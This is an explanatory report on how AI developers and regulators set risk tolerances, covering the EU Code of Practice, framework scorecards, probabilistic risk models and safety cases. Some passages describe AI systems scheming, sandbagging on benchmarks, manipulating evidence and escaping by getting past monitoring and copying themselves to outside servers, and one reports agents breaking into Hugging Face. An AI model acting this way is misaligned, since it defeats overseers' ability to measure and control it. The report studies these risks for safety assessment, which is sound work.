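The Code, a voluntary way for companies to comply with the EU's AI Act, gives the idea of a risk tolerance some legal weight. Its chairs drafted the safety chapter for about 5 to 15 developers of the most advanced models. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, each company must describe and justify its criteria for accepting a systemic risk, including its risk tiers. It must outline the safeguards it would need at each tier and estimate, with its assumptions, when it will have a model beyond the highest tier that any of its models has reached. It must also disclose whether governments or other outsiders influence its decisions to proceed.

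Before putting a model on the market, the company identifies the systemic risks, analyses them and determines whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that companies still choose how much risk is acceptable. In its view, the requirement is valuable because they must choose in advance and so can't adjust their tolerance just before a release. The protection is only partial because companies can update their frameworks, although each update must include a log of what changed and why.

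A company can also comply with the Code without giving a probability. In METR's template, which is based on an earlier draft of the Code, an unacceptable tier for cyberattacks describes a model that can carry out attacks autonomously. The template mentions the scale and probability of harm among the considerations behind the tier, but the tier itself is a capability threshold.

### How developers' frameworks score

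SaferAI has also measured how far companies are from its approach. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored the published frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria. Risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance each count for a quarter of the total. Each criterion gets a score from 0%, for no mention, to 100%, and firm commitments score higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

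Setting a tolerance makes up 35% of the analysis and evaluation score, or just under 9% of the total. The two criteria that require numbers in the tolerance are together worth less than 5%. A company could therefore give no probability and still score above 90%, so the absence of numerical tolerances explains only a small part of the low totals.

| Company | Overall score | Score for setting a tolerance |
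|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 7% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 16% |
| G42 | 24% | 7% |
| Meta | 21% | 22% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 4% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 7% |
| xAI | 16% | 13% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 3% |
| Magic | 11% | 9% |
| Naver | 10% | 3% |
| Cohere | 8% | 3% |

No company expressed its tolerance as a combination of severity and probability. The closest attempts gave a severity without a probability. xAI set a threshold of more than a hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism, but did not state a tolerance for loss of control. Google DeepMind said that its levels for misalignment were exploratory and so had no explicit acceptance criteria. No company showed that its safeguards would keep the remaining risk within a tolerance, or gave a measurable target for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for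 attempts to bypass a model's refusals.

SaferAI scored other organisations against its own framework, so a low score partly measures disagreement with SaferAI. It also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third, which Stelling and colleagues disclose. Their ranking differs from others. For example, AI Lab Watch, another scorecard, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, whereas SaferAI puts Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to their focus on written commitments, and acknowledge that a company may do more or less than it publishes. Some of the texts they scored are also out of date, including Anthropic's policy from May 2025, which the company replaced in February 2026, and a version of Google's framework that predates its tracked capability levels.

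None of the twelve companies appears to have replied publicly. They would probably repeat the Frontier Model Forum's earlier argument that estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to base decisions on. The scores give that argument some support. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 75% on governance but only 39% on analysis and evaluation, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that the methods for analysis and evaluation may not exist yet.

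But a company can describe the outcomes it won't accept without estimating anything. Meta scored 75% on that criterion because it lists catastrophic outcomes in each area of risk it covers, and Google DeepMind scored 10% because it refers to "severe harm" without defining it.

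## The case for estimating the probability of each step to harm

Stelling and colleagues suspected that the methods companies need to analyse AI risk properly may not exist yet. Several research groups have been trying to build them by assigning an explicit probability to every link between an AI system and a disaster, so that each intermediate state becomes a term in one calculation. Capability scores and safeguards then matter because they change some of those probabilities.

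People who estimate the probability of each step to harm admit that their numbers are often poor, but they argue that a number can at least be proved wrong, while nobody can refute a forecast that AI will "significantly" increase cyberattacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a forecast that damage will rise tenfold. If yearly damage then stays flat, someone has to find the estimate that was wrong. Working step by step can also identify the step that holds attackers back, which is where defenders should put their effort. It can also reveal dangerous combinations, since two abilities that look harmless in separate tests may be enough for an attack when one model has both.

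### Fault trees and Carlsmith's six steps

Engineers often draw the links as a tree. A *fault tree* traces an accident back to the causes that could combine to produce it, while an *event tree* traces a first mishap forward through what could happen next. If an outcome needs several causes at once, the tree joins them with an AND gate and their probabilities multiply. If any one cause is enough, the tree joins them with an OR gate, and the outcome is at least as likely as its most likely cause.

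Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for an AI that improves itself until it can dominate the world, and then uses that power to cause a global catastrophe. Six conditions must all hold:

- Self-improvement can produce a superintelligence.
- People build the AI that starts the process.
- Containment fails.
- Human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail.
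- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

Barrett and Baum gave no probabilities because many of the values were highly uncertain. Their tree is still useful because it shows which events to watch for and where an intervention would act. For example, review boards could stop a risky project from starting, and confinement could stop a finished system from escaping.

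Developers can take safety measures before and during an AI's self-improvement. Barrett and Baum were also unsure whether the failure of one set would be enough to make the AI's goals unsafe or whether both had to fail, so they marked that gate in the tree "AND/OR?". If each set had an independent 10% chance of failing, the chance of unsafe goals would be 1% if both had to fail and 19% if one failure were enough.

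In their model, Barrett and Baum assume that humanity losing control of its future is not in itself a catastrophe, so loss of control is an intermediate state in their tree. Anyone who regards permanent loss of control as the catastrophe would stop the calculation a stage earlier and get an equal or higher probability.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated the chance that AI systems seeking power in ways nobody intended would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He gave each step toward that outcome a probability, assuming the earlier steps had already happened.

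| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand their strategic situation | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build safe ones than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 14% |
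| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The estimate is quite sensitive to its inputs because it multiplies several probabilities together. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five steps would raise the original estimate from 5% to 12%.

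The fourth step is an intermediate state that a risk manager might track. On these numbers it has a 14% chance of happening, and if it does, catastrophe follows 38% of the time. Other researchers later turned the argument into a software model, and participants in a workshop on it found $1 trillion of damage an awkward intermediate stage. It might be awkward because a careful AI system could do very little damage until it was too late to stop, and a trillion dollars of losses from many unrelated failures might never threaten human control.

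### Adapting probabilistic risk assessment to AI

Carlsmith's estimate covers one kind of disaster from all future AI, but a company or regulator needs to assess a particular system. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to do that, starting from probabilistic risk assessment, the method behind the limits on core damage in nuclear reactors.

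Probabilistic risk assessment needs a lot of adapting for AI, because a neural network has no separate parts with known failure rates, and an AI system may also fail in ways nobody has diagrammed. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the task to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

Assessors using the method ask what hazards could arise from each of the system's capabilities, its knowledge, and the tools and access it has. This is meant to stop them from assessing only the dangers people already talk about. They then trace the path from each hazard to harm in society and record the evidence and assumptions behind every estimate. If the hazard is unauthorised access to sensitive information, for instance, they might identify possible routes of attack through analysis and run tests to gather data on which ones work. A workbook combines the results into a report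 card with overall risk estimates.

According to Murray and colleagues, the likelihood part of the method is a short chain:

P(harm) = P(the capability exists) × P(someone misuses it, given that it exists) × P(harm occurs, given misuse)

Assessors choose a band for each probability instead of an exact figure, because there is no accident record to justify more precision. Bands reflect this uncertainty better than point estimates, but multiplying them widens the range. If each of the three probabilities could be anywhere within a tenfold band, their product could be anywhere within a thousandfold one. The chain also has to change for loss of control, where the middle probability would be the chance that the system itself uses the capability against its overseers.

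Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against unacceptable events. Developers can't easily give such guarantees for AI models whose workings they don't understand. An error in a probability estimate would therefore matter more for AI than for a reactor that also has to meet fixed design rules.

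### SaferAI's cyber models

SaferAI has worked out the stepwise method in most detail for cyberattacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine risk models, each for a different type of attack. They combined types of attacker, target and method, then removed combinations that were unrealistic, rare, near-duplicates or unlikely to benefit from AI. The nine that remain range from amateurs sending phishing emails to a leading state stealing secrets. Two pairs differ mainly in the victim's size, to test whether AI lets attackers move up to larger, better-defended targets.

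Every scenario uses the same basic formula:

Expected yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

Murray and colleagues divide an attack into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of what attackers do, such as getting into a network, moving through it and stealing data. An attacker must succeed at every step in the scenario, so the chance of success is the product of the steps' probabilities, each conditional on success at the step before. If the attacker can try two independent ways to complete a step, with probabilities *a* and *b*, the step succeeds with probability *a* + *b* − *ab*.

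Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year. An attack has five steps, each with a 50% chance of success, and a successful attack does $1 million in damage. About 3% of the 1,000 attempts succeed, causing about $31 million in damage a year. If AI raises the chance of success at one step from 50% to 80%, the damage rises to $50 million. It also rises to $50 million if the chances stay the same but AI leads 30 more groups to make attempts. A test of hacking ability might detect the first change but would probably miss the second.

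Murray and colleagues estimated a baseline for each factor, assuming that AI gives attackers negligible help, from incident data and reports by police, government agencies and security companies. An outside expert reviewed each baseline. To test this process, the team falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one reviewer, and he objected to all three.

They then had to connect an AI model's test scores to the factors. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier pilot that linked one benchmark to one factor. The full version uses two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. The team ranked the tasks by difficulty and picked five from each benchmark. For every factor and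 task, an expert estimated how likely an attacker with full access to an AI model would be to complete the corresponding step if that task were the hardest the model could reliably solve. Anyone who knows a new model's score can then look up the probabilities without going back to the experts.

Collecting the estimates took a lot of work. Of 43 cybersecurity experts invited, nine agreed to take part, and they covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. That scenario has ten factors and five difficulty levels, so each expert made 50 estimates and then reviewed them in a second round. Each estimate included a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the true value lay between them. Between rounds, the experts discussed their reasoning in a workshop run by superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events.

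For the other eight scenarios, the team had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five security experts with different backgrounds. One human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

The last stage is a *Monte Carlo simulation*, which repeats the calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. On each run, the computer picks one expert, draws a value for every factor from the range that expert gave, and multiplies the values. Together, the runs give a distribution of possible yearly damage.

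### What the cyber models found

In the simulation, expected damage rose above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios when attackers had the best AI available in October 2025, represented by a model that solved 55% of Cybench tasks and 12.5% of BountyBench tasks. Expected damage was significantly higher still with an AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks.

Risk fell in two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. Claude reasoned that the AI tools of the time would hinder skilled attackers. But some of the fall comes from how Claude made its estimates. Its ranges were narrower than the baseline ones, which removed some of the highest values and lowered the average.

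Amateur phishing had the largest increase from current AI, but it is also one of the scenarios that the benchmarks fit worst, because neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests the ability to deceive people. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this gap. Claude's explanations about personalised emails and research on victims are plausible, but they have little basis in the benchmark scores that were supposed to anchor the estimates.

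The largest spread was between the human experts and Claude on the one scenario that both estimated. Claude's estimates of the probability of completing a step were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, so the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times Claude's. If the same pattern holds for the other eight scenarios, their results are too low.

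The human experts also disagreed with one another, mostly about quantities, and they disagreed more as the benchmark task got harder. One expert's estimate for attacks with AI was a third of the baseline without it. Another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty. Answers like these matter in a panel of only nine people.

Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions. A company could not use them to show that it was keeping expected damage below, say, $500 million a year. The results are more useful for showing where the uncertainty is. The experts agreed fairly well on how AI ability would affect the technical steps of an attack, but much less on how many people would attack and how much damage they would do. More hacking benchmarks would do little to settle those last two questions.

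### What the calculation leaves out

The simulation treats some factors as independent when they probably aren't. Each step is conditional on the one before it, and all the factors depend on the benchmark score, but Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model the link between the chance of success and the number of attackers. Easier attacks should attract more attackers. Suppose that 100 groups attack if the chance of success is 10%, that 300 attack if it is 30%, and that the two cases are equally likely. If each group makes one attempt, the cases produce 10 and 90 successes, an average of 50. Multiplying the average number of groups, 200, by the average chance of success, 20%, gives only 40. The simulation captures a little of this effect because it takes all the factors in a run from the same expert, and an expert who expects easy attacks may also expect many attackers.

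A standard risk network would also include a "leak" term for routes to harm that nobody has modelled. Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity, which assumes that no harm bypasses the modelled steps within each scenario. They also favoured types of attack that have happened before. They defend this choice for a forecast covering the next twelve months, but it would miss something new, such as an AI agent attacking on its own initiative. They expect to underestimate the total when a few extreme events cause most of the damage, and they would model those events separately.

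The nine scenarios also do not add up to an estimate of total cyber risk that a company could compare with its tolerance. The team had to make each scenario very specific before experts could give credible estimates, so the scenarios cover only part of cyber risk.

Adding more steps would not necessarily improve the estimate. An expert who estimates whether a state could break into a network can draw on all they know about past break-ins. If the question is split into five parts, the expert may overlook a way in, and different experts may imagine different attacks for each part. The combined estimate might then not correspond to any attack that could happen. Murray and colleagues therefore stop dividing a step when the choice of parts would introduce more error than a single overall judgement.

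### Asking experts about outcomes

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study that leaves out the steps to harm. It surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. There were three rounds, and 214 people completed all three.

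The study covered 24 risks, from privacy violations to AI misalignment. Experts rated severity only for risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy. The experts did this twice, first assuming that governments and companies add no new safeguards specific to AI, and then assuming that they make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts.

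| Risk | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030, no new safeguards | With pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Eighteen of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm without new safeguards, and five did with them. Even with the safeguards, none of the 24 fell below 5%. These probabilities can't be added together, because one disaster could count under several risks.

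These estimates are also easy to misread as forecasts of mass death. Murray and colleagues estimate that cybercrime already causes hundreds of billions of dollars in losses, so a $100 billion loss is a fairly low threshold for that category. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a much stricter definition, 800 million deaths in one case, produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. They also acknowledge that their experts are risk specialists who may be more worried than most, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. There is a separate dispute over whether either group's estimates can be trusted as predictions.

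Saeri and colleagues wanted to compare many risks on one scale, and they don't argue that estimating outcomes is better than estimating steps. They explain that dividing the 24 risk categories further would have asked too much of a panel that also had to rate 14 industries and seven groups of people and organisations. SaferAI needed 50 estimates per expert in each round for a single type of attack, so a study of the steps in all 24 risks would have been very large.

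Asking experts only about outcomes hides the reasons they disagree. Saeri and colleagues found that experts differed sharply over the probability of catastrophe. Two people who answered 5% and 40% for misalignment might disagree about how capable AI will be by 2030, whether it will try to evade control, or whether anyone could stop it. They may even have had different disasters in mind. Carlsmith's table would show which of these it was. The same problem affects the estimates with safeguards, where the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities falls by almost half. The results don't show which link the safeguards would break, and the experts may have imagined quite different policies.

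### How far this reaches loss of control

Most stepwise estimates with numbers concern misuse. Besides the cyber models, Murray and colleagues describe Luca Righetti's estimates of how much the chance of a lone terrorist starting an epidemic would rise if AI helped more science students make a pathogen as complex as influenza. Murray and colleagues believe their method also applies to loss of control, but they have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks. Barrett and Baum's tree for loss of control has no numbers. Carlsmith estimates probabilities, but they are one person's judgement and aren't based on measurements that a company could repeat.

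The terms in the SaferAI formula have rough counterparts for an escaping AI agent. The number of attackers becomes the number of agents in a position to escape, and the attempts become the times each one tries. The steps would include getting past monitoring, copying itself to an outside server and staying there unnoticed. Developers can test some of these steps, but the other terms are much harder to estimate. For ransomware, SaferAI could start from years of records about criminals and then estimate how AI would change the risk. Murray and colleagues point out that loss of control has no such baseline, because the risk does not exist without AI. The 2025 pilot also concluded that early estimates for unprecedented risks would have to rely heavily on experts.

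The number of attempts also works differently for AI agents than for criminals. Criminals are motivated by money, and past crime is a reasonable guide to how many of them there are. An AI agent might never try to escape, or thousands of copies might try in the same week because they share a flaw. Multiplying the average number of attempts by the average chance of success would hide the risk of many attempts at once. If 1,000 copies each have an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of trying, there will be about one attempt. If they all act alike, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of 1,000 simultaneous attempts, which are much more likely to overwhelm the people monitoring them.

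The calculation also depends on accurate test results. If a model deliberately does badly on a benchmark, or testers fail to draw out its full ability, every probability based on its score will be too low. Murray and colleagues expect that, once their networks include the chance of this happening, it will affect the results more than any other number in them. This is a measurement problem for cyberattacks by humans, but for loss of control, the AI system taking the test is also the possible attacker.

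## The case for a written safety argument in place of a number

If a company estimates that one of its AI agents has a 1 in 10,000 chance of escaping this year, outsiders can do little to check the figure. They have no record of past escapes to compare it with, and a year without an escape would be unsurprising even if the true chance were 1 in 10. The company could instead write out why it believes the agent won't escape, in enough detail for someone else to find any mistakes.

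A *safety case* is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a stated setting. Google already requires one for models at its critical levels. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the practice to industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport, where companies used to show that a product was safe by following design rules. Accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to question this approach, because a company that followed the rules had little reason to examine the safety of its whole system.

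In a safety case, a developer must explain why its test results mean that the system won't cause unacceptable harm. Reporting that it ran the best available tests is not enough. Reviewers start by assuming that the system is unsafe. Buhl and colleagues think that writing the argument down is useful in itself, because the developer or an outside reviewer may notice a step that doesn't hold. A developer can also choose methods that suit each system, which matters when systems change every few months.

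People who favour numerical estimates reply that a number can at least be proved wrong, but this is much easier for common events such as phishing than for rare disasters. Showing by counting alone, with 95% confidence, that a system causes a disaster less than once in 10 million years would require about 30 million system-years of observation without one. A claim such as "the agent cannot reach the internet from its test environment" is much easier to check, because a single successful attempt refutes it.

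### How the claims fit together

Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for a model that anyone with a free online account can use. The developer defines unacceptable risk as a chance of 1 in 10 million or more per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. It then makes an *inability argument*, meaning that the model isn't capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries. To support this, it draws up capability red lines, which are abilities the model must not have. Arranged as a tree, with the evidence that Buhl and colleagues list under the claim it best supports, the argument looks like this:

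- The yearly chance that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below 1 in 10 million.
  - The model could not cause serious harm even if it tried.
    - The red lines cover every ability it would need. (Evidence: a report on how the developer searched for risks, and a record of the experts it consulted.)
    - The model does not cross any red line today. (Evidence: test results, and a report from outsiders who tried to draw out dangerous behaviour.)
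    - The model will not cross one while the safety case is in force. (Evidence: a forecast of how much people will improve the model after its release.)

The developer allows for a year of improvements in prompting and supporting software, and for some further training. Once the model improves by more than that, the developer has to write a new safety case.

The lower claims are about intermediate states on the way to a catastrophe, such as crossing a red line. The developer claims that no red line has been crossed or will be crossed soon. It also claims that the red lines cover every necessary ability. This claim addresses the bypass, in which an ability the developer overlooked could lead to a catastrophe without crossing any red line.

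Like Google's thresholds, an inability argument lets the developer avoid estimating the conditional probability of catastrophe. Once a model crosses a red line, the developer loses this advantage and has to argue that its safeguards work or that the model won't use its abilities to cause harm.

An ordinary safety framework leaves much of this reasoning unstated. A developer can follow its framework fully and still have thresholds set at the wrong levels. Buhl and colleagues therefore want a safety case to justify the thresholds as well as show that the model is below them.

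### The states that the 2024 sketches rule out

In 2024, several groups worked out what such arguments might look like. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) described four types, which developers would rely on as AI becomes more powerful. Developers could first argue that a system is unable to cause harm. For more capable systems, they could argue that control measures are strong enough, or that the system is trustworthy despite being able to cause harm. If AI systems become much more powerful than people, developers might have to defer to AI advisers that have proved credible.

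*Towards Evaluations-Based Safety Cases for AI Scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to loss of control. An AI system schemes when it pursues goals its developers didn't intend and hides its abilities and aims. A developer could argue that a model can't scheme, that it can't do harm by scheming, or that the controls around it would prevent an unacceptable outcome even if it tried to cause one. Balesni and colleagues acknowledged that many of the assumptions behind these arguments had not been confidently satisfied.

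Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) develop one branch in more detail for cyberattacks in *Safety Case Template for Frontier AI*. They identify specific ways a model could help cause harm, choose test tasks to represent them, specify how to run the tests, and connect the results to the claim that the model lacks the dangerous abilities.

| Sketch | Argument | State the developer has to rule out |
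|---|---|---|
| Clymer and colleagues | Inability | The model is able to cause a catastrophe |
| Clymer and colleagues | Control | The model can get past the safeguards |
| Clymer and colleagues | Trustworthiness | The model would use its abilities to cause harm |
| Clymer and colleagues | Deference | The AI advisers are wrong or can't be trusted |
| Balesni and colleagues | Scheming inability | The model is able to scheme |
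| Balesni and colleagues | Harm inability | A scheming model could do serious harm |
| Balesni and colleagues | Harm control | A scheming model could defeat the controls |
| Goemans and colleagues | Cyber inability | The model has the abilities that a dangerous attack requires |

Developers can test for some of these states much more easily than others. A tester can check whether a model completes a hacking task, but finding out whether a capable model would choose to cause harm means predicting its behaviour in situations that nobody can safely stage, and the model may recognise the test. Other researchers have designed control protocols for using a model even if it is trying to cause harm, so that its intentions matter less.

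### How sure the developer has to be

Most of the claims in these sketches are either true or false. As an illustration, Buhl and colleagues include a probability of 1 in 10 million in the objective. This is within the range that regulators in other industries accept for accidents that kill 1,000 people. Buhl and colleagues also want the developer to explain how confident it is in each claim, which brings back much of the difficulty.

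If an argument needs five claims to be true and the developer is 95% sure of each, it can be as little as 75% sure that all five hold. The chance that the argument is wrong can also matter far more than the risk estimated in it. Suppose a developer is 99% sure of its safety case, and the yearly chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000 if the case is wrong. The 1% doubt contributes a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000, a hundred times the limit in the sketch. To meet that limit of 1 in 10 million, the developer would have to be 99.99% sure, and it's hard to see how anyone could be that sure of an argument about a neural network.

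Stephen Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify this kind of doubt in *Assessing Confidence in Frontier AI Safety Cases*, using an inability argument about cyberattacks. They found this difficult, but the attempt helped improve the argument. They also had language models play a panel of experts who revised their estimates of the lowest-level claims over several rounds. This makes the process easier to repeat, but as with SaferAI's simulated experts, agreement among copies of a language model is weak evidence that they are right.

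There is also little direct evidence that safety cases prevent accidents. Buhl and colleagues note that practitioners mostly consider them effective, but critics believe they create a false sense of assurance because it is so hard to write an adequate one or review it well. That concern is stronger for AI, where the company that knows the most about a model also writes the case for releasing it. In March 2026, Feakins, Habli and Morgan described the debate about safety cases for the most advanced AI as nascent in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*.

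### Anthropic's argument against sabotage

Anthropic adopted this approach gradually. In 2024 it stopped specifying its tests in advance, because predefined tests could miss new risks or be stricter than necessary, and began to require an affirmative case that a model was far enough from the company's capability thresholds. Its 2025 policy, as quoted in *All the Lab's AI Safety Plans*, called for a case explaining how it had reduced the risks from models with misaligned goals "to acceptable levels". Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also uses arguments in place of lists of controls for future models. The company had found such lists "overly rigid".

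One threshold in the policy covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate ability to pursue goals and deceive on their own. A system reaches it when it could plausibly carry out sabotage, deliberately or inadvertently, "leading to irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". Anthropic expects this to apply first to models used inside AI companies. These models might interfere with the training of their successors, or with the evidence people use to judge whether those successors are safe.

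This definition is unusual because it refers directly to the conditional probability of catastrophe. Sabotage counts only if it raises that probability substantially and permanently. A model that deletes a colleague's files has misbehaved, but it hasn't done this kind of harm. The definition therefore connects the intermediate state to the end state more closely than a test score could, but applying it requires an estimate of how much an act of sabotage raised the chance of a later catastrophe. Anthropic doesn't specify how much is substantial, and an increase from 1 in a million to 2 in a million could mean something very different from an increase from 1% to 2%.

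At this threshold, Anthropic recommends that every developer of advanced AI make a "strong argument" that its systems won't carry out such sabotage. The argument can be simple at first and rely mostly on what the models can't do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, developers would probably need a combination of evidence:

- limits on the models' access, along with code review, so that they have few opportunities for sabotage
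- tests showing that they can't carry out irreversible sabotage, which generally means sabotage that nobody notices
- monitoring of how the company uses them, or restrictions on their behaviour
- evidence that they don't tend to deceive, manipulate or sabotage users.

Anthropic expects to keep meeting this standard itself but doesn't guarantee it, because models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. A separate threshold covers cases where AI does much of the research. In those cases, Anthropic wants assessors to consider that AI systems may have manipulated much of the key evidence.

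An obvious weakness of the policy, which Anthropic acknowledges, is that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. Anthropic would prefer that third parties, probably under national regulation, decide which arguments are adequate. For now, its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether its own reports are adequate, then send them to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company.

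Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and shares the unredacted version with at least 200 employees. It must get an outside review if a report covers a model above the automated research threshold and omits information that a reader would need to judge the risk. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review in other cases. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic and should know how tests of AI can mislead. They publish their disagreements, but Anthropic doesn't need their approval to proceed.

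### OpenAI's safety cases for training

Companies have mostly used safety arguments to decide whether to release a model. OpenAI began to apply them earlier in development after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that developers would struggle to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

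The guidelines cover training the model to behave as intended, containing it, and monitoring it, but not its later use inside or outside the company. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, OpenAI recommended that developers stop rewarding models for cheating on tasks, attack their own test environments to find gaps, and keep unalterable records of what agents do. It also wants live monitoring that misses few dangerous actions and can pause a training run automatically. It recommended that developers track whether models recognise tests and set thresholds at which this blocks a run. A written argument can therefore still depend on intermediate metrics and fixed limits.

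OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes a safety review before each move a model makes, first from an isolated research environment to practical work by OpenAI employees, and then to availability outside the company. During training, OpenAI can't yet rely on the model's good behaviour, so it relies more on isolation and monitoring, and trains its most advanced models without live internet access. It also has teams of its strongest models try to break out. As a model gets broader access, its alignment matters more. At each stage, OpenAI judges whether the combined protections are "sufficient" for the model's capabilities and access.

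Outside groups will also test some of the reasoning. On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would work inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, while Transluce looks for gaps in the company's own alignment tests. OpenAI says the assessments complement its safety cases.

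Apollo's task shows what subclaims about loss of control can look like in practice. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will assess four claims:

- Training did not give the models an incentive to subvert safeguards.
- Strong tests and simulated attacks don't bring out subversion.
- The models haven't attempted subversion during use inside the company.
- If a model were planning subversion, its reasoning would be detectable.

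One confirmed attempt inside the company would refute the claim that there have been none. But the value of a clean record depends on the claim that the monitoring would have caught any attempts. Suppose assessors initially think there is a 10% chance that a model is prone to subversion. If the monitoring would catch 90% of such models and never raises a false alarm, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 1%. If it would catch only 20%, the chance stays above 8%.

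thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that their access falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September, when he pledged to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the missing material affects its conclusions. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

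These assessments also depend on measurements. In *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026), OpenAI acknowledges that it can't claim progress in alignment without measuring it. It uses fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and audits that try to provoke failures.

### What tolerance the words express

None of these documents sets a numerical limit on the chance of losing control. Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes with its models, grade the overall risk from misalignment as "very low" for Claude Opus 5 and "low" for the later Claude Opus 5.5. The grades show that Anthropic thinks the risk has risen, but not by how much. "Very low" and "low" might mean 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 50. Without a stated period and outcome, people who agree on a grade could still have very different estimates of the danger.

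Because Anthropic released both models, it must tolerate risk up to at least the level it calls "low". Its policy contains neither grade and doesn't specify one that would stop a release. Anthropic instead commits to explaining whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. The acceptable level of risk therefore depends on the benefits, so the company might accept a "moderate" risk from a model it considered valuable enough. OpenAI's standard of "sufficient" protections is no more definite.

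The strength of a safety argument is also separate from the level of risk. A developer could have excellent evidence that the yearly chance of disaster is 1 in 100, or a weak argument that it is 1 in a million. When Anthropic asks for a strong argument that sabotage won't happen, it sets a standard for the evidence but doesn't specify how much doubt can remain.

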